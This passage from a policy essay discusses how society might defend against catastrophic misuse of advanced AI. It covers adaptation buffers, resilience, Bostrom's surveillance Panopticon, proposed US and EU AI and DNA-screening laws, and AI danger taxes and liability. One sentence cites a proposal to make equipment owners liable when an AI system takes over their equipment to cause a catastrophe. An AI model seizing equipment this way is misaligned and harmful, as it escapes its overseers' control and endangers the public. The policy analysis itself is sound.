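Software has no equivalent chokepoint once people can download a capable model. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that society should strengthen its defences during the "adaptation buffer", the time between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. She thinks preventing its spread altogether would require increasingly intrusive controls as the ability became cheaper to reproduce. Project Glasswing is one attempt to use such a buffer.

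The buffer may be too short for governments. Recent estimates put open-weight models about 3 to 10 months behind the best closed ones, but the new DNA policy will take full effect about 29 months after the executive order that called for it. Defenders who wait for a dangerous ability to appear before responding will therefore often be late, unless they need only a software patch.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident that society will have time to adapt. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools and change how they work. They prefer resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, to keeping powerful AI in a few hands, which they think would create single points of failure. They would also place many defences at the point of attack. For example,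 a request to an AI model for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can look for other signs of fraud.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of where safety comes from is close to Nielsen's, although they reject his premise of a coming superintelligence. Their argument that adoption is slow is less reassuring about defence than about employment, because hospitals and government agencies adapt slowly, whereas a small group of attackers needs nobody's approval to try a new tool. The argument is stronger when attackers also face delays, such as the need to run experiments.

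Resilience has a practical advantage over measures aimed only at AI, because much of it is worth having even if Nielsen is wrong. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural pandemic as well as a deliberate one. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) sets out a US strategy that also covers detecting outbreaks and identifying who caused them.

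If biological disasters became frequent or severe enough, people might be willing and able to protect ordinary buildings much better. Nielsen notes, slightly tongue-in-cheek, that high-containment laboratory space costs very roughly $1,000 per square foot, which is similar to property in San Francisco. Resilience cannot help, however, with a disaster that leaves no survivors.

### Watching people to catch attackers

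Bostrom describes a far more drastic measure for a world in which individuals could cause mass destruction. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI systems classify the wearer's activity and send anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the person or call the police. He writes that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For today's population, that is about $1.15 trillion a year. The price is hypothetical, but falling costs for cameras, data storage and AI make it plausible.

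The larger difficulty is accuracy. Suppose 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning mass murder. A system that flags 99 per cent of them and one in 10,000 other people would flag about 800,000 innocent people, or roughly 100 for every plotter. It would also miss 80 plotters, which is far too many if a single success could devastate civilisation. Officers might respond by detaining people on weaker and weaker evidence. Bostrom thinks that if easily made nuclear weapons had already destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

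He acknowledges that the same system could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority persecute everyone else. Governments could build it in advance and leave it mostly unused, since they might have only days to respond to a new danger. But he concedes that even a system on standby could make oppression more likely. A worldwide tyranny with such a tool might be almost impossible to overthrow, so building the system could lead to an outcome as bad as many of the disasters it was meant to prevent.

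Surveillance also fails when the watchers do not understand what they see. Nielsen imagines a nineteenth-century military leader visiting the Manhattan Project. The visitor could guess from its scale and secrecy that it was important, but could not work out from nineteenth-century physics what the uranium was for. Officers watching an ASI-assisted laboratory could be just as puzzled. Surveillance is therefore better suited to known dangers than to the undiscovered ones that worry Nielsen most.

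Nielsen still thinks surveillance is worth exploring, because fire alarms, nuclear inspections and aviation safety all depend on some form of it. He calls his goal "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning surveillance that can stop catastrophes while preserving or even improving people's liberties. He uses "provably" to mean with very strong guarantees, since nobody can prove mathematically how a real institution will behave. Some guarantees could come from laws, such as those requiring search warrants, and others from institutions with reasons to expose one another's abuses.

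Cryptography could provide further safety measures. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, so a DNA screener could check an order without seeing the customer's design. Similar methods could keep the list of dangerous sequences secret, since the list could help an attacker.

These protections are easiest to design when the watcher only has to answer one narrow question, such as whether an order matches a list. The Panopticon has to detect anything suspicious in anyone's life, and nobody knows how to do that while keeping most of what people do private. Nielsen accepts that his general goal can't be achieved with current understanding, and he expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

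### What the new laws cover

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The EU's AI Act already requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models.

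Nielsen worries about a case that would be a demanding test for these laws. A legitimate laboratory uses obedient AI to make a discovery, and someone else turns the published result into a weapon. The table gives a rough judgement of how each measure would help.

| Measure | What it regulates | Likely help in this case |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (US proposal) | AI developers and their models, with no binding federal safety standards | Little |
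| MONITOR Act (US proposal) | Release of advanced models, which would need approval | Some, if regulators foresee what a model will help people discover |
| SAFE AI Act (US draft) | AI developers, including how fast they increase capabilities | Could delay the discovery |
| EU AI Act (in force) | AI systems and the companies that provide or use them | Little |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 (US bills) | Sales of synthetic DNA | Could stop the weapon if it needs DNA that a screener recognises |
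| US policy on high-risk life sciences (adopted) | Research with dangerous potential consequences | Could stop the research if reviewers foresee the danger |

AI laws mostly address how models and their developers behave, which includes some kinds of misuse. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, for example, companies should consider whether a model could help someone develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But the EU's AI Act regulates AI, so it barely covers what people do with a published discovery. It also exempts military uses and models developed solely for scientific research.

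The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but that liability would not cover a model that did exactly what a legitimate user intended. The Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. This power fits Nielsen's argument much better because it could slow dangerous discoveries even if the models behaved well. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months.

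The measures that most directly address the concern that aligned AI could expose the world to dangerous technologies are about biology rather than AI. Lawmakers need not put every protection into an AI law, and rules about DNA or dangerous experiments have the advantage of applying whatever tools people use. But these rules cover only dangers that someone has already thought to regulate.

### Who would pay

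Few customers will pay to protect strangers from a danger that may never appear. Governments can pay for such protection with taxes, but this funding is not guaranteed. NIST's duties under the new DNA policy, for example, depend on available funding.

Nielsen suggests an AI danger tax, which would charge companies for the risk they impose on other people. In principle, the tax should equal the expected harm. If a model added a one in 100,000 chance per year of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the tax would be $100 million a year. But if experts' estimates of that chance ranged from one in a million to one in 10,000, the tax could be anything from $10 million to $1 billion a year.

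An AI danger tax would be hard to set because governments struggle to agree even on the size of harms they understand much better. Nielsen notes that US estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon emissions were roughly $50 under Obama, less than $10 under Trump and over $200 under Biden. The tax would also make harmless users pay for the risk that others create. Nielsen proposes starting with narrower taxes, such as one on security vulnerabilities, where officials could learn how to measure the harm.

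With liability, nobody has to set a price in advance, because a court can assess the damage afterwards. But a company with $100 billion in assets could pay at most 1 per cent of a $10 trillion loss, so it would have too little reason to prevent one. Liability also could not be enforced after an extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. If there were survivors, they would have to show who was responsible, which would be very difficult if the harm came from a chain of legitimate discoveries.

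Buterin would hold users liable, along with the companies that build models or offer them as services. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give them a reason to secure their computers and laboratories, which would add protection outside the AI systems. But it would also put much of the burden on organisations that were themselves victims of the attack, some of which could not afford good security.

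Companies sometimes support safety rules because they expect to profit from them. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, argues that mandatory screening would favour companies that already meet high standards, because suppliers that refused to screen would lose access to the world's largest market. Major American suppliers have endorsed such a law.

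Commercial incentives helped protect the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade before it backed a worldwide phase-out, and it was well placed to sell those substitutes. Companies that sell vaccines, air filters or secure software could likewise gain from rules that required more protection. It would be harder to persuade the leading AI companies to support a pause in AI development, because a pause would restrict their main product without giving them an obvious replacement.
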